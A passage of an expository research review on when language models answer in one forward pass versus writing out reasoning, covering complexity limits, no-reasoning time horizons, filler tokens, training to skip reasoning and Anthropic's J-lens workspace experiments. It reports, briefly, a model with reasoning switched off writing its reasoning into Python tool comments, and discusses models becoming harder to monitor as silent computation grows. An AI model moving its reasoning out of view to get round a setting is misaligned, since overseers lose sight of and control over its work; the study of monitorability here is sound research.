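The question about France, with Marseille as the alternative, belongs to the easier group. In this group, the three models on average favoured the right city over the alternative at every layer. This is consistent with the finding that factual answers become the top prediction halfway through the layers or later, because "Paris" can rank above "Marseille" while "the" ranks above both.

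Hu, Lepori and Franke then compared the models with people. For the capitals, 56 people typed their answers and 41 others chose between two cities. For the animals, the researchers used existing recordings of how 108 people moved a computer mouse towards their choice. In many cases, adding the measures taken across layers to the model's final probabilities improved predictions of people's errors, response times and mouse movements. The strength of the relationship varied greatly, and many combinations of model and measure explained almost none of the differences between questions. Larger models weren't always better predictors. The researchers collected human answers only for capitals with a tempting rival, so we can't use these results to compare how quickly people name the capitals of France and Illinois.

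Reading times show a much smaller effect. Riccio and Maturo measured where in the network the probability of each word changed, using ten models and nearly 82,000 words from eight collections of English reading data. People spent slightly longer on words that the models resolved in later layers, and on the words that followed them. In the strongest result for GPT-2 models, a typical difference in depth added about 1 per cent to the time spent on the word itself. Depth improved predictions of reading time by only about 2 per cent as much as the word's probability did, and the improvement varied so much between collections that it might not appear in a new one.

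Among equally probable words, those settled in later layers were more often function words such as "and" or "in", the opposite of what you would expect from Gupta and colleagues' layer figures. Part of the difference they found between "the" and nouns may therefore be due to how predictable the words were.

These comparisons support the modest claim that models settle on an answer in later layers for some of the questions and words that slow people down. They don't show that models have a fast, intuitive system and a slow, deliberate one. Chicago's early lead and Springfield's recovery both happen within one forward pass. Chicago could lead early because of additive recall, if some heads boost well-known cities in Illinois before others boost capitals.

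Written reasoning is a closer parallel to slow thinking, because its length can vary from question to question. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on 160 problems that people had also solved. The model wrote more on the problems that took people longer, with a correlation of 0.34 at its low effort setting and 0.30 at its high one. High effort raised accuracy from 53.8 to 69.2 per cent on the third of the problems that people found hardest, but did not improve it on the easiest third.

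## When a model needs written steps and what makes it write them (2022 to 2026)

A model may answer a question directly because one forward pass is enough to find the answer, or because it has learned not to write reasoning for questions of that kind. It can also write reasoning it doesn't need, or skip reasoning that would have helped. An explanation of fast answers therefore has to cover both what a single pass can compute and when the model has learned to write reasoning.

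### Why a fixed number of layers is a limit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve any problem outside the class TC⁰ in a single pass. They compared the transformer with a circuit, a network of simple gates. Each gate takes any number of ones and zeros and outputs 1 if enough of them are 1. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of a fixed depth can solve it however long the input is, with the number of gates growing no faster than some power of the input's length.

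The proof assumes that the number of bits in each activation grows only as the logarithm of the text's length. For a text of a million tokens, this is a small multiple of 20 bits. Today's models typically use 16 or fewer, so the assumption is realistic. The circuits are also uniform. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) explains that this means one program with very little memory can construct the circuit for any input length. Uniformity rules out getting around the limit by storing ready-made answers in a different circuit for each length.

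TC⁰ includes adding and multiplying long numbers and sorting long lists, all of which people do step by step. As far as anyone knows, it excludes problems in which each step in a long series depends on the result of the one before. The parallel design that makes it practical to train transformers on enormous amounts of data also prevents long chains of computation in a single pass, which Merrill and Sabharwal call the parallelism tradeoff. They expect any equally parallel design to have similar limits.

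Written steps relax the limit. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T steps of reasoning can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. Roughly, the model writes the output of one gate at a time, and each pass does only a small calculation because it can look up the earlier results in the text.

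A token chosen from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries only about 17 bits at most, and nothing else from the last layer reaches the first layer of the next pass. But that is plenty for the output of a gate, a digit or the name of a state.

### A thousand rearrangements of five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and a model has to work out where each cup ends up after 1,024 rearrangements listed in the prompt, such as "swap the first and third" or "move the last cup to the front". Each rearrangement is a permutation, and applying them in turn is called composing them. If the model can write down the order of the cups after each move, no pass has to do more than one rearrangement.

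Without writing, following the list move by move would take 1,024 serial steps. The model could instead combine the first move with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, all at the same time. That leaves 512 combined moves, then 256, and after ten rounds only one. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) describes weights that carry out this method with log₂k + 1 layers for k permutations, which is 11 layers here. By its formula, the vectors would need 130 numbers each. Kaplan's small model has 28 layers and 1,536 numbers per token, more than the method would require.

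This doesn't contradict the limit, because the number of layers still has to grow with the list. Complexity theorists widely believe, but haven't proved, that no circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can handle lists of every length. But doubling the list adds just one layer, so a model may not reach the limit until the list is very long.

A model may not learn the shortcut during training. In experiments by Li and colleagues, chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on permutations, especially in models with few layers. It also helped with repeated squaring, where each step squares the previous result and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Starting from 3 with a divisor of 77, for example, gives 9, 4, 16 and 25. No comparable shortcut is known for this task when the divisor is a huge number that nobody can factor.

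Another theorem shows how loose such bounds can be for questions of ordinary size. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) considers a single layer that has to apply the same function over and over, as in finding someone's teacher's teacher's teacher. For a function defined on n items, the number of written steps must be at least some constant times

√(n / (H · d · p))

H is the number of attention heads, d is the length of the vectors, and p is the number of bits of precision. For a layer the size of GPT-2 small's, with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16 bits, H · d · p is 147,456. If we ignore the constant, the formula requires more than one step only when the function covers more than about 147,000 items. The theory gives a good reason why some problems need written steps, but we can't use it to determine whether a particular question about dates or prices does.

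### Where written reasoning helps

In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) combined results from more than 100 papers and ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain of thought helped a lot with maths, logic and other tasks that involve manipulating symbols, but very little with most others. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, answering directly was almost as accurate as using chain of thought unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

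They also had models write a plan for solving the problem, then had either the model carry out the plan in words or a conventional program execute it. The program worked better. Much of the benefit of chain of thought therefore seems to come from keeping track of intermediate results, as the theory of serial steps would suggest. The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, before most developers trained models specifically to reason at length.

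Written steps sometimes help a model recall a single fact, even though they shouldn't be needed on this account. Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that turning on reasoning let models correctly answer one-step factual questions that they almost never got right without it. Part of the gain came from the extra computation that more tokens provide, whatever the tokens mean. Writing down related facts also made the right one easier to retrieve, but a model that invented related facts was more likely to get the final answer wrong.

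These gains occur on facts that a model has stored but doesn't reliably retrieve. A model that already answers "Paris" every time cannot improve on that question. The result complicates the idea that recall is parallel and only calculation needs written steps, because here a model writes several sentences to find one fact.

Parallel processing also continues when a model writes out its reasoning. In *How to Think Step-by-Step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) traced how Llama 2 7B reasons in writing about invented categories. At each step, several attention heads supplied the answer in parallel, some taking it from the original question and others from the reasoning the model had already written. This is direct evidence that parallel pathways don't distinguish direct answers from written reasoning.

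### The growing range of direct answers

Models have quickly become better at answering directly, while their depth has grown slowly, which suggests that depth alone does not determine what they can answer this way. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt measured this progress in Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, using fairly easy competition problems that models had to answer with no written reasoning. He reported the results as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for problems that the model gets right half the time. The horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling every nine months. The human times are Opus 4.5's own estimates, not measurements of people.

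The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published newer results in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, alongside the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The best model tested earlier had reached about 6 minutes. At Greenblatt's doubling rate, going from 3.5 to 40 minutes would have taken more than two and a half years, but it took less than one. This comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different problems or estimated human times differently.

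*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports more detailed results from tests in September 2026, most of which required a one-token answer. The table shows Astra's accuracy on some of these tests when it used no reasoning tokens.

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Following a chain of up to ten lookups | 100% |
| Arithmetic | 100% |
| School maths word problems | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 89% |
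| Chess puzzles | 78% |
| Competition maths | 77% |
| Sudoku | 31% |
| Crosswords | 24% |
| Hashing (scrambling data by fixed rules) | 20% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle with sums) | 15% |

The perfect score on ten lookups is striking next to the modest success of smaller models on two-hop questions. The failures on Sudoku and KenKen are at least as informative. These puzzles usually require a solver to try a number, follow its consequences and perhaps take it back, and each step depends on the one before. They are not especially hard for people, and Astra can presumably state the rules correctly.

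Since Astra did almost perfectly on ten of the tests, it is difficult to say where its overall time horizon lies. A curve fitted to the one-token tests puts it at 2.5 hours. When the testers added ten hypothetical tests of 2 to 96 hours, all of which they assumed Astra would fail, the estimate fell to 18.7 minutes. The fitted curve is then approximately

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / 18.7)^0.554)

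where t is the human time in minutes. It falls very gradually. Astra would succeed on 80 per cent of problems that take a person a minute and a half, and still on about 26 per cent of those that take two hours. There is no sharp boundary between questions that fit in one pass and questions that don't, at least when we measure difficulty in human time. The testers' own best guess for the horizon is 15 to 40 minutes.

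### Filler tokens

Researchers can give a model more computation without letting it write any reasoning by adding filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, between the problem and the answer. As one reader explains in a comment on Redwood Research's blog, the model can work on the problem at each filler position, and the position that produces the answer can attend to what those positions computed. Filler placed before the problem would be useless, since no position can attend to what comes after it.

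Filler tokens help to separate parallel from serial computation. At layer 10, the answer's position can read only what the filler positions held after layer 9, so filler doesn't lengthen the longest possible chain of steps. Three hundred filler positions add a lot of parallel computation but no depth, while a written chain of thought adds both.

Early models couldn't use the additional positions. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that filler didn't improve Claude 2's or GPT-3.5's results on common question-answering and maths tests, although small transformers trained to use filler could match chain of thought on certain tasks. By late 2025 this had changed. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, Greenblatt found that filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition maths from 45 to 51 per cent. Repeating the problem many times had a similar effect.

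One objection is that the filler might have just made the prompt look like one that calls for a careful answer. Greenblatt tested this by removing the text that explained the filler's purpose, and accuracy hardly changed, at 50.4 per cent against 51.1. This weakens the objection but does not rule it out.

Astra gains more. The next table adds the improvements measured in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* to its scores without filler.

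| Filler tokens | Competition maths | Hashing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1% | 20.4% |
| 10 | 79.2% | 21.5% |
| 100 | 86.6% | 24.3% |
| 500 | 89.5% | 24.1% |
| 1,000 | 88.7% | 24.9% |

With 500 filler tokens, Astra corrected more than half of its mistakes in competition maths. Even 1,000 tokens corrected only about 6 per cent of its mistakes in hashing, a task that feeds each result into the next calculation. We would expect this if many competition problems benefit from more parallel work and hashing mainly needs more serial steps. However, this compares only two tasks, and the testers didn't design the comparison to test this explanation. Filler can also make a model less accurate. Ten filler tokens lowered Astra's score by 14 points on a multiple-choice test of strategic reasoning.

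The filler results are probably the best support for the parallel account in this area. They show that a model can use extra parallel computation to give correct direct answers to problems much harder than naming a capital.

### Why the range has grown

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) found that models reasoned better without written steps when the base model, the version before any training in reasoning, had lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Some changes in architecture also improved reasoning without written steps.

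OpenAI has since published its perplexity figures, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. They changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. The shape of the curve is uncertain because OpenAI held back only a small amount of text for this measurement and the models don't all tokenize text the same way. But the timing fits the sudden rise in what models can answer directly.

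OpenAI's Astra has a new architecture that runs text through some of its layers more than once, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*. It can therefore take more serial steps in one pass than it has separate layers. OpenAI says it has limited the looping but hasn't published the number of loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* gives a guess of three or four.

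Part of Astra's success may therefore come from more serial computation rather than more parallel features. Nobody outside OpenAI can separate the two effects yet. A fair test would be to train two models on the same data, one with loops and one without, and compare their direct answers on tasks such as KenKen and hashing.

### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

Models that can answer a question without written steps often write them anyway by default. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) asked several models for the sum of 2 and 3. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, worked out the answer 13 times in a single response. The reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as conventional models to reach the answer.

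A shortage of layers can't explain why QwQ wrote so much, since much smaller models add such numbers in a single pass and QwQ's own first solution was correct. The cause was its training, which had rewarded long reasoning that ended in right answers and hadn't penalised unnecessary steps. Chen and colleagues found the same tendency on sets of maths problems, where the first solution was usually right and the later ones added little.

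Companies have since tried to match the amount of written reasoning to the question. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a separate program called a router sent each message either to a fast model or to one that reasons first. The choice depended partly on how complex the request seemed and whether the user had asked the model to think hard. A user of such a system might get "Paris" at once because the router chose the fast model before either model had processed the question.

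Other products leave the decision to the model. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of companies' controls for running models, describes Anthropic's adaptive thinking, in which the model decides for each request whether to reason and how much. Users can set a general level of effort but can't predict exactly when the model will reason. On his weblog, Simon Willison lists five effort levels for GPT-6 Astra, from "low" to "max", and the model has no setting that turns reasoning off.

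The September tests avoided this by setting the effort to low and telling Astra to give its final answer as the first token. It complied in all of the roughly 71,000 responses in the filler experiments, using no reasoning tokens. The same model would normally reason about many of those problems, so whether it wrote out its reasoning depended on the prompt and the settings as well as the problem.

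Turning off a model's reasoning setting doesn't guarantee a direct answer if the model has access to any tool that accepts text. Greg Burnham noticed that Opus 4.5, with its reasoning turned off, found another place to write when given research-level maths problems. It repeatedly called a Python tool, filling the code with long comments and having the program print something simple, and its scores barely fell.

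### Training a model to skip its reasoning

*AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model can learn when to reason. The researchers gave each response to a maths problem a score, and reinforcement learning made responses with higher scores more likely:

score = δ · s + R − R₀

R is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. R₀ is the model's average accuracy on that problem before this training, when it always reasoned first. The value of s is 1 if the response skips reasoning and 0 if it doesn't, and δ is a small bonus for skipping, such as 0.05. The table gives average scores for three problems with invented accuracies, assuming the model's accuracy with reasoning hasn't changed.

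| Problem | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Average score with reasoning | Average score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.05 |
| Medium | 90% | 87% | 0 | 0.02 |
| Hard | 60% | 20% | 0 | −0.35 |

Training pushes the model to answer the easy and medium problems directly and to keep reasoning on the hard one. It favours a direct answer whenever skipping the reasoning lowers accuracy by less than five percentage points. On the medium problem, the model learns to accept slightly lower accuracy for a shorter response.

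A model that always reasons would never learn to skip the reasoning, so the researchers forced half of the sampled responses to start without any. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the method cut the average length of responses to maths problems by 53 per cent and slightly raised accuracy.

The developers choose the bonus δ. If they doubled it, the model would answer more problems directly, including some where reasoning would have been useful. Two models with the same abilities could therefore differ in which questions they answer directly. Still, the accuracy terms make the decision depend on what the model can do in one pass, so a well-trained model's choices roughly indicate when it needs reasoning.

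### Signals of difficulty inside the model

To decide whether to write out steps before it writes anything, a model must have some estimate of how hard the question is. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, looked for such an estimate in 60 models by training linear classifiers to predict human ratings of difficulty from the models' activations. On problems from an American maths competition, the correlation between the predictions and the human ratings reached about 0.88, and predictions were generally better for larger models. Ratings based on how often language models solve a problem were much harder to predict.

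A classifier can find information that the model never uses, as the random networks in earlier experiments showed. So the researchers also shifted activations along the direction they had found. Shifting them towards "easy" made the models more accurate and less likely to make things up. The direction evidently affects how a model responds, but the experiment doesn't show that it helps determine whether a model reasons.

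Researchers can also alter how much a model writes by changing its activations directly. In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025), Lin, Fu and colleagues identified a direction in the activations that separates short, quick reasoning from long, careful reasoning. Adding or subtracting this direction made a model speed up or slow down. They combined this with a running estimate of difficulty, so that the model moved quickly through easy parts of a solution and took longer over hard ones. With no additional training, this produced small average gains, raising accuracy by 1.3 per cent and cutting token use by 8.6 per cent.

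In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) took models with no training in long reasoning and added directions that trigger particular habits, such as checking a result or trying another approach. A trained reasoning model guided when to trigger each habit. This recovered up to 91 per cent of the difference in maths performance between the two kinds of model, although the researchers intervened on only 12 per cent of tokens. This suggests that much of what reasoning training teaches is when to use these habits. However, 91 per cent was the best result, and the method still relied on a trained reasoning model for the timing.

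Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, suggests that a model with more loops may need to write fewer reasoning tokens, and adds that a larger model would have the same effect. If models wrote only as much as they needed to, extra loops should make them write less, because each loop adds computation per token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) varied the number of loops in two Ouro models and found that the amount of writing stayed about the same on most of eight tasks. The study changed the loops in finished models, and models trained from the start to use more loops might well learn to write less.

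### What parallel activation leaves unexplained

Whether a model writes out steps explains several facts that parallel activation can't. QwQ had features active in parallel when it added 2 and 3, just as Claude does when it adds 36 and 59, but it still wrote 13 solutions. Astra runs through the same layers whether or not the prompt tells it to answer immediately. A ChatGPT user's wait can depend on a router that is separate from the answering model. In each case the capacity for parallel computation stays the same while the amount of writing changes, so training, settings or instructions must cause the change.

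But a model that answers at once can still be wrong. When Astra followed the same instruction on every task, it got all the lookup chains right but 85 per cent of the KenKen puzzles wrong. Explaining that difference requires an account of what happens inside the forward pass. Parallel pathways are plausibly part of the explanation, along with the number of serial steps a pass allows.

A model loses nothing by skipping its reasoning on "What is the capital of France?", and training like AdaptThink's would reward it for doing so. That explains the absence of reasoning better than parallel features do. The decision to skip probably does rely on parallel features, though. The model has to judge the question before it writes its first token, so features for difficulty and familiarity must be active in the same pass as the features for France.

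## Which tasks survive when silent working memory is disrupted (2026)

To answer a two-step question directly, a model must store the first result until the second step can use it. If simple questions don't require this, disrupting a model's silent working memory should impair its direct answers to harder questions but not to simple ones.

The most direct test of this is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and drew on global workspace theory from neuroscience. The theory holds that many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel without our awareness, and that a few of their results enter a shared workspace, where other processes can use them for reasoning and speech. The researchers looked for a similar structure in language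 models and took no position on whether the models experience anything.

### The words a model is ready to say

Their main tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Suppose we change the activation h at one layer and position very slightly. This changes the final layer's activations at that position and at later ones. For small changes, a matrix called the Jacobian describes the effect. The researchers calculated this matrix at many positions in 1,000 passages of text and took the average for each layer:

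J = average of ∂(final activation at this position or a later one) / ∂h

J-lens: scores = U · norm(J · h)

U is the unembedding and "norm" is the rescaling step. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that h generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The logit lens is the special case where J leaves h unchanged.

Averaging is meant to remove the effects of particular contexts. In one passage, a feature for France might raise the score of "Paris" only because the passage is about to name a capital. Over many passages, the average mostly reflects the feature's general tendency to make the model say "France". Counting later positions also matters because, as Nanda points out in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, "basketball" is unlikely to come straight after "Michael Jordan" but quite likely to come up later.

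The tuned lens is less useful here because it tends to skip to the answer. On a question that requires identifying the planet Mars to reach the answer "red", it showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, whatever the model's real depth. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". Through most of the network, the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, which the researchers consider an advantage.

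Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector at each layer. There are more of these vectors than dimensions, so enough of them combined could produce any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the activations that a few J-lens vectors can produce when added with positive weights. They usually allow up to 25, because about that many are active at once in the middle layers. Beyond that, another J-lens vector improves the reconstruction of an activation no more than a random direction does.

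The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activations, so most of what is active in parallel lies outside it. Several vectors can also represent one idea, so 25 vectors do not amount to 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were readable at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole list of 80 became readable after the first few, including words the model had not reached yet. The model was apparently representing "animals" with many animal names.

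### Intermediate results inside one pass

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how strongly the activation pointed along the "spider" and "ant" vectors, then swapped the two values at every position and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

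They repeated this with 50 two-hop questions, replacing the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The answer changed to match the new concept in 54 per cent of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This shows that the models use the intermediate concept, as did the swap of Texas for California in the Dallas example.

Nanda considers whether a model could name the capital of the country that makes champagne without working in serial steps. It might activate a general "Frenchness" and the idea of a capital city in parallel, which would add up to "Paris". Swapping "France" would then work only because it changes the Frenchness, and swapping "Paris" should work equally well at the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5, however, swapping the intermediate concept, such as "France", took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping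 the answer, as we would expect if the model finds the country first.

Nanda and two of his students got a different result in a smaller open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They built a J-lens for it and found that swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. Nanda suspects that their questions were too easy and contained pairs such as France and Paris, which the model may relate by simple addition. If so, the model answers some questions that seem to need two steps with something closer to a parallel sum.

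Gurnee and colleagues also checked that the J-space itself matters, not just the general direction of a concept. For 90 two-hop questions, they built a vector for the intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from other prompts that implied it. They then split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part carried roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the vector's variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in 6 per cent when the researchers held the J-space part at its normal values.

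Longer calculations show the order in which intermediate results appear. Opus 4.5 answers "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" correctly with 49. At the last position, 21 reached the top of the J-lens ranking around layer 71, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 ranked first only in the final layers. The researchers also changed each number at one layer at a time, using average activations from other sums rather than J-lens vectors. Changing the 21 altered the answer around layer 71 but had no effect at much earlier or later layers. Changing the 42 altered the answer around layer 79. Because this second method doesn't use the lens, the order is unlikely to be an artifact of the lens.

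Further swaps on the same sum in Sonnet 4.5 show that later steps operate on these numbers. Replacing 21 with 63 moved the model's answer towards 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 moved it towards 70, which is 63 + 7. The model also seems to represent "* 2" as a single concept, "doubled". When the researchers replaced it with "tripled", the answer became 70 (21 × 3 + 7).

In the first addition, by contrast, swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, and 21 appeared in the J-space already computed. This would fit how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36+59, using parallel pathways for a single sum. The J-space would then hold the results that one operation passes to the next. But the operands may also be present in a form that the J-lens vectors for number tokens don't match.

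Nanda's team failed to reproduce the arithmetic and rhyme-planning results on Qwen. Nanda thinks mistakes by his team or the model's weaker abilities could explain both failures. Shi's swaps had already shown that smaller open models use intermediate entities in two-step questions. The evidence for longer silent calculations in this form comes only from Claude.

### Naming a language and writing in it

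The same information can go through the J-space for one task and bypass it for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text never names, followed by different requests. At the positions of the request, they swapped the J-lens vector for that language with the vector for another language. The table shows the results for a Spanish passage.

| Request | Normal response | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
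|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway (it does) | Yes | Yes |

Results were similar for all eight passages. The word "Spanish" was about equally readable with the J-lens in every task, so being able to read a word there does not prove that the model is using it. To continue the passage, the model must still represent the language, evidently in a way that the swap did not affect.

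The swap in this test left the passage itself unchanged, so the model could have copied the language from there. A second experiment avoids this problem. Language models track the length of a line of text to determine when to start a new one. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of a fixed width and swapped every number in the forties for one in the sixties, this time at all positions.

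When the model only had to continue the text, no numbers were readable in the J-space and the swap did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked for the line length, numbers appeared, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked for the first letter of the length, even more numbers appeared, although the model never wrote one, and the swap changed the answer from F to S. So the model can bring a quantity into the J-space when a question requires it, but otherwise uses the quantity without doing so.

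Gurnee and colleagues call processing automatic if it doesn't depend on the J-space. In flexible processing, by contrast, the request determines what the model does with a piece of information. They attribute the difference to flexible tasks needing a common format that many circuits can read. The weights provide some evidence for this. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions, but amplified the output directions of ordinary neurons only about as much as random ones. A result in the J-space can therefore be the product of serial steps and also the input to many circuits working in parallel.

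### Fourteen tasks with the J-space suppressed

The broadest experiment removed whatever the J-space contained. At each position, the researchers found the ten most active J-lens vectors and deleted the activation's component along each. They did this over a narrow, medium or wide range of layers, which they called light, medium and heavy ablation. They spared the ten tokens the undisturbed model was most likely to output, because deleting those would have stopped the model from saying the answer even if it had worked it out.

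The next table groups the fourteen tasks by how Sonnet 4.5 did under heavy ablation.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| At or near the normal score | MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), SQuAD (finding an answer in a given text), sentiment, grammatical acceptability, odd one out |
| Well below the score of an intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions, TriviaQA (open quiz questions), analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, translation, summaries, sonnets |
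| Depends on written steps | School maths (GSM8K), which held up much better with a chain of thought than without |

On the two-hop questions, the score fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. On ordinary text, the same ablation changed the next-token predictions much less. Where the predictions did change, the model had often inferred an unstated fact about the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Without that fact, the model still wrote fluently, but its continuation was more generic.

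The maths result bears most closely on written reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues think that a model that writes down its steps no longer has to hold them internally. The ablation leaves the written steps in place, so the result supports the usual explanation of why chain of thought helps. However, the ablation method may exaggerate the difference between written and silent reasoning. It doesn't remove the model's ten most likely outputs, which normally include a number the model is about to write but need not include a silent intermediate result.

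The same rule makes the results for the surviving tasks harder to interpret. In a multiple-choice test, the letters A to D are presumably always among the likely outputs, so the ablation spares them. A sonnet or a summary depends on many words the model has yet to write, and the ablation can delete those. Some of the gap between the first two rows may therefore reflect the difference between choosing an answer and composing one.

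Distance in the text also seems to matter. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, describe a preliminary test that came from their discussions with Anthropic. The model sees sequences in which the first word determines the last; for example, sequences starting with "violin" always end with "river". Ablating the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent.

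### The trouble with simple facts

The evidence is mixed on whether models recall simple facts automatically. If they do, a model should still be able to name the capital of France after the ablation. Gurnee and colleagues list one-step factual recall among the automatic tasks, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for a general audience, says that recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space. But performance on TriviaQA, which asks for facts, collapsed under the ablation.

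Another of their experiments used a question almost identical to the one about France. In prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "France is on the continent of", they swapped the vector for "France" with the one for "China", and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. The researchers tried sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, with twelve swaps for each kind.

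| Topic | Swaps that changed the answer to match |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals together | 34 of 96 |
| Numbers | 0 of 48 |
| All | 76 of 192 |

At double strength, 101 of the 192 swaps worked. Swaps mostly failed where the original concept was already weak in the J-space. For numbers, the researchers can't tell whether the model works outside the J-space or represents small numbers in a form that doesn't match their J-lens vectors. The intervention worked best on facts about countries, which are the standard example of simple facts.

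A swap and an ablation test different things, though. The swap shows that the circuits that look up a capital will use a country placed in the J-space, but not that they need it there. Information about France outside the J-space might be enough when nothing contradicts it. "France" is also a word in the prompt, unlike "spider", so swapping it is close to changing the question. The model's answer for China therefore shows where the lookup gets its input, but adds no evidence of an extra step.

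The fall on TriviaQA is harder to explain away because the researchers only removed information there. Quiz questions may often take more than one step, which would make them more like the two-hop questions than like "What is the capital of France?". Alternatively, the ablation may disturb the enrichment of the subject. "Basketball", for example, is not a likely next word after "Jordan", so the rule that spares likely outputs wouldn't protect it at that position. The ablation could then delete some of the information that additive recall depends on. Nobody has tested this, but it would be easy to check by ablating only the subject's position.

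Performance on MMLU, which also tests knowledge, survived the disruption, perhaps because MMLU lists the possible answers and recognising the right one requires less of a model than producing it. The results suggest that open recall often depends on the J-space, even when the model answers quickly, while recognition is largely independent of it.

Removing a single concept has more mixed effects. The researchers wrote sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, which implies France. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to name either that country or a different one, and deleted the vector for "France" in the early part of the workspace (layers 38 to 54). Across 63 such items, the model named the implied concept about as well as before, but when told to avoid it, the model failed about five times as often. Deleting the vector in late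 layers made the model less likely to say the word in either case.

The model therefore seems to need an early representation of an answer in the J-space to hold the answer back, but not to produce it. This suppression carries out an instruction, unlike the copy suppression in GPT-2.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't depend on the J-space, though they say they can't predict which tasks these are. Answering TriviaQA questions is not automatic by this definition. Calling a task automatic can't explain why the model can still do it after the ablation, because the term is defined by that result.

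### Half one country and half another

Global workspace theory predicts that information enters the workspace abruptly. When a stimulus is just strong enough for people to notice, brain activity tends either to surge or to die away, which neuroscientists call ignition. To look for something similar, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 tokens that don't exist in any text. They took a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' token vectors:

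input = (1 − α) · country B + α · country A

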